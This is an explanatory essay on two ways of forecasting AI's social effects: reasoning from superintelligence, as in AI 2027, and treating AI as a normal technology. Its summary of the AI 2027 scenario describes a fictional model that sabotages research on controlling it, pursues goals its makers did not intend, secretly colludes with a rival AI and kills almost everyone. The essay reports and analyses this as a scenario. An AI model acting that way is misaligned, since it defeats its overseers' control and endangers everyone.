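# Superintelligence Scenarios or Present-Day Systems: How to Analyse AI's Near-Term Effects on Society

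## What the two approaches are and how the dispute arose

Predicting how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect society in the next several years requires an assumption about how capable AI will be. Some researchers assume systems much like those that companies sell today, and study how people and institutions adopt them. Others assume that AI will soon surpass the most capable humans at nearly everything, and work backward from that outcome. The two groups' apparent disagreements about jobs or elections are often disagreements about these assumptions.

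The two approaches raise different questions about what AI will do to office work by 2032. An analyst who starts from present systems asks which tasks in an insurance office the software can do reliably, how long the insurer will need to rebuild its procedures around it, and whether the claims clerks will find other work. An analyst who expects superintelligence by 2030 has little use for those questions, because by 2032 the insurer would have had two years of access to machines better than any clerk, manager or executive. This analyst asks whether anyone still hires people for office work, who controls the machines, and what everybody lives on. The first analyst might predict modest job losses, mostly among new recruits, while the second might predict almost no human office jobs. These predictions don't contradict each other, because each analyst has worked out what follows from a different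 premise, and both could be right about what follows.

In April 2025, two opposed camps published the rival essays *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. That November, writers from both camps explained together how AI could displace workers, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that as long as AI can automate only some tasks, a worker who loses one task can probably switch to another. A clerk who no longer has to summarise files, for example, could spend the day on disputed claims. But an AI that learns new work as well as the best humans do would also be better than the clerk at switching, and would take over the disputed claims too.

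### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. Strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold. It means AI that can learn, adapt, act alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and so can do virtually everything they do, faster and more cheaply. The joint essay calls this "humans in the cloud". People use both terms loosely, and two experts who give different dates for "AGI" may mean different thresholds. There is also a dispute about whether the terms refer to anything definite. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists on the normal technology side of the joint essay, think that AGI in any sense is a property of a system and its surroundings together, so no laboratory could build it in isolation.

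Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI capabilities caused by that loop. The loop would not necessarily cause an explosion, because even if AI did all the research, progress could still be limited by something AI cannot speed up, such as collecting data from the real world.

A capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Deployment makes a capability available to users in a product. Diffusion is the slower process by which people and organisations change how they work to use a technology. In the insurance office, a model that reads claim forms accurately in a test has the capability, and a software firm that sells a claims-reading program has deployed it. Diffusion happens over the following years, as the insurer retrains staff,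 rewrites its sign-off rules and settles who pays when the program gets a claim wrong. The slides for Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* give a programming example in which large language models are the capability, an AI code editor is the product, and individuals who make simple apps with the editor are the early adopters.

Three more terms concern what sort of statement somebody is making. A scenario is a detailed story of one way events could go, which need not be the likeliest. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, ideally with a probability and a date. Readers easily take one for the other, as happened with *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues. They offered it as their best guess, told as a story, and described it as "one of many possible futures". In November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstandings: 2027 had been their modal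 year for AGI, meaning the single likeliest one, and their medians were somewhat later. (Someone might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year gets, and still think it likelier than not that the event falls after 2030.)

A conditional claim is a claim that something will happen if a stated assumption holds. For example, a person can accept that "if companies deploy strong AGI by 2030, most office jobs will be gone by 2032" while thinking there is a 2% chance of that deployment. Both analysts' answers about office work are conditional claims, though headline writers would report either one as a forecast.

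### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

For years, people usually described this dispute as one between "near-term" and "long-term" AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared how five published texts used those labels and found that they referred to four separate things: capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity. Even a single author could switch between these meanings. For example, in a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is.

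Capabilities concern which AI someone studies, such as a program that now helps doctors with diagnosis or a future system that could run the whole hospital. Impacts concern when the effects occur, whether this year or several decades from now. These are separate questions, since present systems can have long-term effects and advanced systems could have near-term ones.

Present-day AI systems can have very long-lasting effects. If lenders and employers sort applicants with biased software for ten years, the people it marks down lose income and opportunities, and their children start life at a disadvantage. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether such injustices could become irreversible, and where the changes that data-hungry applications are already making to privacy norms will lead. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2021 paper on AI policy, adds that such effects can leave a society more exposed to the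 dangers of later, more powerful AI. It names surveillance, job automation and military uses as areas where today's disruption could grow as AI becomes more capable.

The opposite combination is a near-term effect of a much more advanced system. For example, a company might release strong AGI, far more capable than anything now on sale, and a bank might cancel its graduate recruitment four days later.

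Certainty is how well people understand a problem. Researchers can measure algorithmic bias in a system that a court or bank is using, but not in an AI that doesn't exist yet. The AI researcher Andrew Ng gave this uncertainty as his reason for setting advanced AI aside, and compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Extremity is the scale of the harm. A fault in a self-driving car may kill a few people, whereas some researchers fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. The funder Open Philanthropy said it was interested in advanced AI partly because of how many people it could affect and how deeply.

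Prunkl and Whittlestone treat capabilities and impacts as two meanings of "when", and certainty and extremity as motives for picking a topic. The two motives conflict, because people who want to work on the largest possible harms usually have to accept more speculation. All four are matters of degree. Their analysis is conceptual and rests on a handful of texts, so it can't establish how common each usage was, but they do show that the confusion damaged a real exchange. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Bostrom's argument had never depended on superintelligence coming soon. The two disagreed about whether work on the risk was important and tractable now, which a survey about dates couldn't settle.

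The office-work question sets a date for the impact, "by 2032", but doesn't specify how capable the AI will be. The two analysts make different assumptions about that.

### From Good's machine to the essays of 2025

The British statistician I. J. Good described both pictures of AI in a short 1962 text, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably reach the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the cost, and that of the baby Newton for a little more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, along with unemployment caused by the efficient robots that the machines would design. He guessed that this would happen in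 1978. But he acknowledged that he might be wrong, and that machines might prove "merely fantastically useful" for information retrieval and similar work. Such machines would still transform scientific research and trading, translate languages, and write mostly uninspired poetry. Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no such limit.

Three years later, Good tightened the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He now thought it more probable than not that the first one would be built within the twentieth century. He also called it the last invention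 that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later writers took very seriously.

Early predictions of human-level machines failed. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces one side of the later split to this disappointment. The field went through a muted period known as the AI winter, and most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular jobs. Talking about human-level machines became bad for a researcher's reputation, though a minority continued to pursue them.

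Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* revived interest in the subject in 2014. In a review, Brundage (2015) found it markedly clearer and more rigorous than earlier work. Its timing was also lucky, because deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, was starting to produce striking results. These results made bold projections more believable and gave everyone else many real applications to study. Celebrities joined the discussion, and a backlash followed. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that fear of superintelligence was a distraction from the discrimination that engineers were already building into machine-learning systems.

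In October of that year Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risk, described the division in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. One group, Baum (2016) wrote, wanted immediate action against an AI catastrophe because it would be so large, even though it might be decades or centuries away. The other thought this premature and preferred to work on existing and near-future AI, including biased software, violent military robots and dangerous cars. He later called them futurists and presentists. Many futurists started with the ethical principle that future lives count equally with present ones, and came to focus on AI because it might affect so many of them. Baum found this ironic, because a principle of equality also underlies opposition to racial bias, the kind of present harm that futurists tended to overlook. Presentists started with existing AI and its effects on people. Baum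 thought the two groups could cooperate. So did Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that it was a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected.

The two sides cooperated little in 2023. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied three days later in their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, whose title refers to their well-known 2021 paper on language models. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but accused it of fearmongering about imagined minds while ignoring exploited workers, mass data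 theft and the concentration of power. On 30 May hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the harms people were already feeling, but this did little to calm the dispute.

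Two studies have since measured the divide between the research communities, now called AI safety (roughly the futurists' heirs) and AI ethics (the presentists'). In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, and that 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two. The communities are separated more by who works together than by topic, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had touched on both fields, according to the study's keyword count.

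Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,536 papers on how seriously each dealt with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged, and only 32 papers were openly confrontational. The high rate of disengagement is limited evidence of a feud, since a technical paper on a fairness metric, for example, has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. The figures do suggest that a small number of people were behind the public rows of 2023, while most researchers kept to their own subject.

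With the essays of April 2025, both sides were writing about the future, and the dispute shifted to how advances in technology change society. *AI 2027* describes an intelligence explosion within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large effects to take decades, as those of electricity did. The two sides also had trouble agreeing on what to ask. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the *AI 2027* side kept asking them what the world would look like in 2027. They answered that it would look pretty much like 2025. When asked next about 2035 or 2045, they declined to supply a scenario, because they think that kind of forecasting makes sense only within the other side's worldview.

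### Four positions

People in this debate now hold four main views, and some hold more than one. The superintelligence view is that superintelligence may arrive within years, so predictions about society must take it into account. The normal technology view is that AI will change society gradually and through human institutions, as electricity and the internet did. The present-harms view is that analysis and policy should start from the documented effects of systems in use. Supporters of the fourth view, which has no settled name, study AI well beyond today's but short of superintelligence, and ask what it would do to society even if nothing stronger followed.

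## The case for reasoning from superintelligence

People who hold the superintelligence view start from AI research. AI companies already use their own models to write code and run experiments, and some have said they want the models to take over the research. If one company succeeds before 2030, AI could improve much faster than it does now, and by the mid-2030s it might be far beyond anything on sale today. People who predict the 2030s by expecting steady improvement on today's AI are assuming, often without noticing, that this won't happen.

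Suppose a labour economist wants to know how many claims clerks insurers will employ in 2035. She measures how quickly insurers adopted earlier software, interviews managers, and predicts a fall of 20%. If there is a 40% chance that automated research will by then have produced machines better than any clerk, her prediction has at most a 60% chance of being right, however good her work is. More interviews with insurers wouldn't help, because the research she left out is happening at AI companies.

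The blogger Scott Alexander and his colleagues put this argument to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It was published by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI in 2024 and which also published *AI 2027*. They expect AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and to become so capable that present calculations about what AI can't do will be "moot". Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that automation of AI research would rise gradually, with no single moment when the loop begins. Alexander and his colleagues accept that, and their own growth curves are very steep but have no jumps. They compare this to Mount Everest, which you wouldn't want to ski down even though every spot is only slightly higher than the spot a millimetre away.

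How much the argument matters for a prediction depends on how likely automated research is by the date the prediction covers. A forecaster who gives it a 1% chance by 2035 can leave it out of an estimate about clerks with almost no loss of accuracy, but at 40%, leaving it out would make the estimate unreliable. Even people who hold the superintelligence view would predict next year's hiring mostly from the software that insurers can buy now.

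### Why progress might not stop at human level

Automated research would change much less if AI then levelled off at about the ability of the best humans. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives reasons to think AI wouldn't level off there. MIRI is a non-profit that wants governments to act aggressively to avert a catastrophe from superintelligence.

Some of the evidence comes from past automation. Once people have automated a computational task, computers have usually gone on to do it far better than humans. In the board game Go, AI took about a year to go from never having won a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. The program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and no records of human play, and surpassed every human player in three days.

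MIRI also compares computer hardware with the human brain. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, while evolution could enlarge the human brain only as far as the birth canal allowed. Because AI is digital, its developers or the AI itself can redesign it quickly, which makes Good's feedback loop possible. MIRI concludes that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists.

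Go is a favourable example for AI, though, because its fixed rules and clear winner let a program play itself millions of times in a few days. Nobody can test a drug or an economic policy that way. The Go results are good evidence that human skill is not a natural limit, but they show little about how fast AI would surpass it in medicine or government.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people are already close to the limit in some important tasks, such as forecasting elections and persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance decides so much of the outcome. The AI Futures Project replies that "the human level" keeps moving. Around 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study forecasters with statistical methods, and he eventually identified a small group who beat everyone previously known. Later, teams and better software did better still. An observer in 1980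 might have thought that professional pundits were already at the limit. Alexander and his colleagues concede that forecasting may have less room for improvement than most fields.

Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies had to collect real-world experience slowly and safely. Those who reason from superintelligence reply that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so an AI that learned as efficiently wouldn't need decades of data. The comparison doesn't show whether researchers can build such an AI soon.

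MIRI goes much further than the claim that AI progress continues past human level. Its researchers expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. That conclusion also requires that such an AI would pursue its own goals, and that those goals would be the wrong ones. A reader can accept that progress continues past human level and still reject either of these further claims.

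### The AI 2027 scenario, step by step

*AI 2027* turns the argument into a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The company concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, to stay ahead of its American competitors and of China. In early 2026 its coding assistants make its research on algorithms 50% faster, and the speedup grows later in the story. Kokotajlo and his co-authors use "50% faster" to mean that OpenBrain gets as much done in one week as it would in a week and a half without the assistants, including the time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

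| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Speed of research on algorithms (people without AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Helps engineers to write code | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Almost matches top experts at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Does the best engineer's coding work, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 4 |
| June 2027 | Does most of the research, while people give high-level direction | 10 |
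| August 2027 | Matches or beats the best people at all the thinking in AI research | 25 |
| September 2027 | A new model, of which every copy is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

By November the AI is vastly better than the best human researcher at AI research, and by December it is a superintelligence.

Coding comes first partly because a computer can check whether a program works, so an AI can practise on huge numbers of problems. "Research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, comes later because its results take longer to arrive and there is less data to learn from. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), that the story's dates began as Kokotajlo's own judgement in 2024. Kokotajlo thought that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that much more training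 on such tasks might be enough. The team later used measurements by METR, a group that tests AI systems, to explain the date for automated coding. METR estimates how long a skilled human would need for the coding tasks that an AI can complete. That time doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months afterwards. If the doublings kept getting faster, by March 2027 AI could succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years.

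For each later step, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, then divided that time by how many times faster the AI would make the work. For example, a step that would take people ten years would take six months if AI made the research twenty times faster.

The story does include bottlenecks. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Yet research goes only four times faster, because the company doesn't have enough computing power for all the experiments these coders could run, and extra coding helps less and less. Better algorithms also supply only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so when research on algorithms speeds up tenfold in June, AI as a whole improves only about five times faster. Algorithms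 can be improved only so far, too. If human researchers would have reached that limit in five to ten years, AI working 100 times faster would reach it in 18 to 37 days.

The government gets involved before most of the public knows what is happening. In early 2027 OpenBrain briefs officials on its unreleased model, mainly on its hacking abilities, and Chinese spies steal the model the same month. The President orders cyberattacks in retaliation, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August the White House has plans to seize other American companies' data centres for OpenBrain, and has asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese ones. Diplomats discuss an arms-control treaty, but officials mostly prefer to extend the American lead.

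Meanwhile, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the newest model is sabotaging research on how to control it. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but honesty only where someone could check, so it learned goals that differ from the ones the company wrote down. An employee leaks the evidence in October. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to stop using the model, with China two months behind.

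The story splits there into two endings. In the racing ending, the committee votes to continue, and the model designs a successor that serves its own goals. Officials come to rely on this successor and give it increasing authority. It later strikes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the resulting AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the company slows down briefly and switches to a safer design, which works. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, the post on his blog Astral Codex Ten that launched the scenario, that even success at controlling the AI would by default leave power with a few dozen technology executives and American officials. He called this "technofeudalism".

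The effects on ordinary work come surprisingly late. At the end of 2026, junior programmers struggle to find jobs, while people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases a cheap model that is better than its own typical employee, and companies almost stop hiring new programmers. Mass job losses come only in 2028, after OpenBrain has had superintelligence for months. By the end of that year, AI-run factories in special economic zones make a million robots a month, and the robot economy can double in about a year, while the human economy takes roughly twenty. In the racing ending, most people by 2029 either go through the motions of their old jobs or live on a generous basic income.

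An analyst who watched only the labour market would therefore see little unusual until very near the end of the scenario. That makes the scenario hard to test with employment figures, since we would expect small effects on jobs in 2026 if it were right. But people could check its claims about revenue, computing power and the speed of AI research early.

### Why the authors told a dated story

Lifland told Filan that many people had warned of an AI takeover without working out how one would happen. A concrete story lets critics point to the step where they think events would go differently. The authors also hoped that more people would read a story to the end, and that it would make the danger feel more real to them.

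They also learned from writing the story. They drafted each period in turn until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from over 100 readers. Lifland told Filan that they spent some time looking for a happy ending that would still work if two or three months weren't enough to make the AI safe. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because the necessary international cooperation was too hard to believe. They kept their existing happier ending, partly so that readers wouldn't think they were certain of disaster.

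The dates in AI 2027 were earlier than most of the team expected. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In his launch post, Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance that events would move faster. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the work began, but it moved later while the team was writing. They kept the original dates because 2027 was still his single most likely year and changing them would have required a lot of rewriting.

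By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to the start of 2035. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made its forecasts slightly shorter again. In a 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research, an earlier milestone than AGI as the group defines it.

Many readers object that nobody can know this much about the future. The story names the month of a spying operation and describes the goals of a machine that doesn't exist, and each added detail makes the full story less likely to come true. Kokotajlo and his co-authors agree that this is an "impossible task", and compare it to predicting the course of a third world war. They reply that the US military still learns from gaming out a war over Taiwan, and that people can grade concrete predictions years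 later, whereas a vague claim that AI will be "transformative" could fit almost any future.

They also separated their best guesses from the details they had to invent. Lifland told Filan that they tried to choose the most likely answers to the big questions, such as whether the AI's goals would differ from its makers' and how far governments would get involved. The particular goals they gave the AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. A realistic story also needs some unlikely events. If a shock has a 3% chance of happening each month, the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%, but a writer who chose the most likely event every month would never include one.

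In 2021, when few people outside the field had talked to an AI, Kokotajlo published a similar story about the years up to 2026. He correctly predicted models that reason step by step, sweeping American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. However, he expected the export controls in 2024 and they came in 2022, and the rise he predicted in AI-written propaganda did not happen. This is an impressive record for one essay, but many people publish predictions about AI, and a reader who hears mostly about the successful ones can't easily tell how much was luck.

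Checking forecasts against events is most useful for the early part of *AI 2027*. The scenario describes its forecasts up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because they mostly extend existing trends. After that, AI begins to speed up its own development and the forecasts become more uncertain. The climb from automated engineering to superintelligence takes about a year in the story, but *AI 2027* says it could plausibly go five times faster or slower, which would mean about ten weeks or five years. Accurate forecasts for 2025 and 2026 would therefore show a good understanding of the trends, but would be little evidence of whether an intelligence explosion follows. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, said in November 2025 that events seemed to be running somewhat behind it.

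Publishing such a specific story had drawbacks that its authors only partly foresaw. Lifland said that the title led many readers to focus on the year 2027, and that fewer people wrote good alternative scenarios than he had hoped.

### Why the boldest adopters would matter most

Even very capable AI might change society slowly if most organisations took decades to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor point to hospitals and courts, which still mostly use old, simple statistical methods to make predictions about people. One sepsis-prediction tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals, so caution is understandable.

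In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander and his colleagues answer that this is the wrong group to watch, because the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, a contract, technicians and training to adopt a sepsis tool, but a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT can just open it. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many of these people started without waiting for their employers to decide.

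Figures like these count anyone who uses a chatbot, including a lawyer who asks it one question a month, so they can't tell us how much professional work has changed. Alexander and his colleagues reply that hours of use are a poor measure of importance anyway. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get an entire tariff policy from an AI in one sitting. (News reports in April 2025 suggested that the US government had done roughly that. The government denied it.)

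Their main claim, though, is about adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. The laboratories come first because they could start the intelligence explosion. They are lightly regulated and unusually good at using AI, and they have strong reason to try each new model on their own research as soon as it works. If AI can automate that research, it will do so even if insurers are slow to change their software. The laboratories would then have superintelligence, which they could use to overcome other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to remove regulations.

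In government, the authors cite a survey in which 51% of employees used AI at least several times a week. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, a step their own scenario had placed in late 2026. Politicians and generals may also accept risks that a hospital wouldn't if they think a rival is about to move first. Government offices that are slow to adopt AI, such as an archive that still keeps its records on paper, can't slow this down much.

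Alexander and his colleagues make a strong case about the laboratories, since AI companies can use their own models without waiting for customers. The later steps in their argument are harder to defend. A laboratory that invented an excellent factory robot might still have to find land, metal and electricity, and win over people who opposed the factory. Alexander and his colleagues admit that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where companies need robots and rebuilt factories, but they expect a superintelligence to help clear them. The argument from bold adopters therefore helps explain how superintelligence might arrive despite slow adoption elsewhere. How quickly the rest of the economy would then change depends on how much a superintelligence could do about physical and political obstacles.

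### Jack Clark's warning to economists

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a version of this case on 17 October 2026 in the Per Jacobsson lecture, at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok. He published the text in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He told an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers that "the singularity" had begun, by which he meant a period when AI drives science and technology forward so fast that people struggle to keep up. This is a weaker claim than saying that superintelligence has arrived. In a separate interview with Wisdom of Crowds, he said he would name 2028 for recursive self-improvement if pressed.

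Clark's economic reasoning starts from the fact that for about fifty years, most countries have employed more and more researchers while the average researcher has discovered less. If AI can do research, countries can get more ideas without training more people. He argued that this had already happened in programming, where Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years, and that science and robotics would follow. His examples from 2026 included AI helping to settle the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra; biologists using AI to design viruses from scratch; and AI systems operating laboratory equipment. He was most struck that largely the same general models did all of this. A company that improves its model's coding may also improve its abilities in biology and hacking.

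These examples are good evidence that AI can contribute to the most advanced work in several fields. They are weaker evidence that science as a whole has sped up, because new drugs still have to go through trials and new batteries still have to go into production. Clark also had a financial interest in high expectations, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he spoke. He acknowledged in the newsletter that he both narrates AI progress and helps cause it.

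EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026) reported that Clark gave the economists a projection from an internal Anthropic model, in which US output could approach $44 trillion by 2030, up from slightly more than $30 trillion. That implies growth of nearly 10% a year, compared with the 2% or 3% after inflation that is normal for the United States. The projection assumes continued progress in AI, according to *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (Cailian Press). Clark acknowledged that it sounded extravagant, and said growth on this scale would require new inventions and new industries. He accepted that AI was already eliminating jobs in call centres, and called the number of jobs that new industries might create a major unknown. He said governments had only a few years left to build safeguards.

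The projected outcome would be extraordinary, but it is modest compared with *AI 2027*, where a robot economy can double in about a year. People who agree that AI will soon transform research can evidently still disagree widely about how the economy will change by 2030. Some economists at the meetings stressed a different constraint. An IMF staff note, cited alongside the lecture in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026), says that infrastructure and adoption will shape the economic gains.

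## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but they disagree with the superintelligence view about how the change will come. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay of April 2025, they argue that AI affects society when people use it, and that people, companies and governments are slow to learn to use a powerful technology. They therefore expect the transformation to take decades, even if the technology improves fast.

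The word "normal" has led some readers to think that Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptics who study only today's chatbots. They corrected this in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, which they had just renamed from AI Snake Oil because they wanted to write less about the present and more about the medium term. Their essay describes a future in which AI is "far more advanced than it is today" and people spend a growing share of their working time directing AI systems and checking the results. One reader, in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, took Narayanan's comments to mean that AI would develop gradually into AGI, or something close to it, over the next few decades.

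Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. They hadn't predicted that models would stop improving, so a weak model was no evidence for their view. By the same reasoning, AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 are no evidence against it. Testing their view would require watching what insurers, hospitals and courts do with better models over many years.

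In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give advice as well as a forecast. They want people to keep control of AI and predict that people will. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which they reviewed in draft, reduces the essay to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies. The choice is to keep people in charge even when it would be tempting to let AI act alone. If companies and governments choose otherwise, the forecast could fail even though the advice was good.

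### Four stages from a method to a changed society

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow from an established theory of how innovations spread. Researchers improve AI methods, and companies turn them into products. Early adopters then learn to use the products, and eventually whole organisations and industries adapt. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan gives each stage its own example, measure of progress and speed limits.

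| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of whether people work better with it | Unreliable models, and the last steps from a demonstration to a finished product |
| Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps | Surveys of users | Time to learn, and concern for safety |
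| Structural adaptation | Software made to order for each client | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The rate at which AI papers are published doubles in less than two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that new ideas arrive as quickly, because researchers may herd around popular ones. They point out that the field neglected neural networks for decades before adopting them as its main method. They also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project answer that every field runs this risk, and that AI research seems to be moving very fast anyway. Capabilities have kept improving quickly since that exchange, so herding seems to slow progress only slightly, but the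 rest of the case for treating AI as a normal technology doesn't depend on this point.

Companies then have to make a dependable product out of a method that works most of the time. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. Users also expect software to do the same thing every time, and language models often don't. Even social media feeds, which run on general machine-learning models, needed up to a million lines of other, handwritten code. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, replies that AI now writes much of this code itself, including about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. AI has clearly made writing software quicker, but for a program that reads insurance claims, somebody must still find out which mistakes the insurer can tolerate and how often the program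 makes them.

Early adopters need time to find out what a product is good for and how to catch its errors. In an interview with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan gave the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI had offered them for about a year, yet fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used them on a given day. Where mistakes are dangerous, organisations also want a track record before they rely on a product, and a product can only build one through use.

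Structural adaptation takes longest. A business software company now builds one product and sells it to thousands of clients, who rearrange their work to suit it. Narayanan told O'Reilly that if AI could produce such complex software from a written request, it would make no sense to sell everyone the same program. Developers would work with each client, or each team, to generate software for its particular needs. He thinks the industry will take decades to reorganise itself in this way, and that the timing has little to do with how fast AI improves.

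His slides also use radiology to show how long a job can last after machines become good at its tasks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks, and he doesn't attribute the growth to any skill at which radiologists still beat AI. The example is good evidence that AI can match people at a job's central task without eliminating the job. It doesn't show what would happen if AI could also do everything else radiologists do, such as discussing a difficult case with a surgeon.

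### The forty years it took to electrify factories

Inventors had a working electric light bulb by 1879, and generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881. Yet in 1900 there was still little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to the History News Network.

The delay came largely from the way owners had built their factories. One huge steam engine drove every machine through belts that all ran at the same speed. Owners stacked several floors around the engine and put certain machines close to it, even if this meant carrying the work back and forth. When they first switched to electricity, many just replaced the steam engine with an electric one, and productivity barely improved. Until about 1910, plenty of owners looked at the cost and chose steam again, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*.

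Small steam engines were very inefficient, but small electric motors worked well, so an owner could spread motors around the factory and arrange the machines in the order the product passed through them. Owners had to rethink the whole factory to gain much from electricity.

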